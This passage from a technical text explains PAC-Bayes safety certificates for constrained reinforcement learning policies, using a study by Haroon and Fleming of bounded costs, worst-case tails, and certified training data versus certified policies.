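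One reply is to certify a different quantity. If the reward is 1 when an episode stays within budget and 0 otherwise, V is the probability of staying within budget, B is 1 for fresh episodes, and the same theorems apply. The service could do this for harmful outcomes in its log. If the log records no harm for any action the new policy might take, the KL is 5, and the weights are at most 10, then the kl bound limits the harm rate to 1.3 per cent. Certifying a much lower rate requires much more data. Showing that a fixed policy causes harm less than once in 10,000 episodes requires about 30,000 fresh episodes without harm.

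A bound can also certify average cost if an episode's cost has a fixed upper limit. Haroon and Fleming ran 2,000 fresh episodes for each policy and set the range to 1,000 in advance, because an episode has at most 1,000 steps. Their bound also uses the observed variance, and its range term adds 3.5 to the average cost. With 100 episodes, that term would have added about 71, far above any budget. On 10 of the 15 tasks, they certified the average cost for every training run.

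A further option is the average over the worst 5 per cent of episodes. For any fixed threshold c, this quantity is at most

c + E[ max(cost − c, 0) ] / 0.05.

The expectation is an average of a bounded cost, so a PAC-Bayes bound applies to it, but dividing by 0.05 makes the range 20 times as wide. The analyst can choose c from a short list fixed in advance, using a union bound over the list.

### A certified training set is not a certified policy

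Haroon and Fleming's main certificate concerns the training data. Their method learns a safety score from comparisons of short clips and uses it to rank whole recorded episodes. It then takes 200 randomly chosen episodes, each labelled as over budget or not, and uses an exact test to find a cut-off such that, with 90 per cent confidence, at most a quarter of the selected episodes are over budget. If no cut-off passes, the method issues no certificate and falls back on a cautious selection. Finally, it trains a policy to imitate the selected episodes.

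The method certified the training set on 4 of the 15 tasks, although its policies stayed within the average budget on 12. One reason is that the label treats a cost of 26 against a budget of 25 as a complete failure. The opposite mismatch also occurred. In the Swimmer task, only 14.5 per cent of the selected episodes were over budget, but the policy's average cost was 59 against a budget of 20. Small imitation errors can lead a policy into states that the data rarely contain. Haroon and Fleming bound the extra cost by 2T²c·ε, where T is the number of steps, c the largest cost per step and ε the imitation error. With 1,000 steps, a largest cost of 1 and an error of 0.001, the bound is 2,000, twice the highest possible cost of an episode.

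A training-set certificate is still useful because it needs no trial runs and several learning methods can use the same data. For example, a stronger learning method exceeded the budget on two navigation tasks but stayed within it when retrained on the certified selections. But someone deciding whether to deploy a policy needs a certificate for the policy itself.

### Bad draws from Q

An average over policies can hide bad policies, too. On the PointCircle1 task, Haroon and Fleming trained five policies that differed only in their random seeds. Three had average costs between 4.7 and 7.3, but the other two averaged 27.6 and 59.1. The overall average of 21 was within the budget of 25, even though two of the five policies exceeded it. The size and quality of the training selection explained only about a tenth of the variation in cost, so the only way to identify the bad policies was to run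 them.

The same can happen with draws from Q. If the certificate is 0.90, the average loss 1 − V is at most 0.10, so by Markov's inequality at most a fifth of draws have a value of 0.50 or less. For the service's certificate of 0.424, the same inequality shows only that at most 96 per cent of draws have a value of 0.40 or less. A service that wants to keep one draw permanently should give it the same held-out test as the mean of Q.
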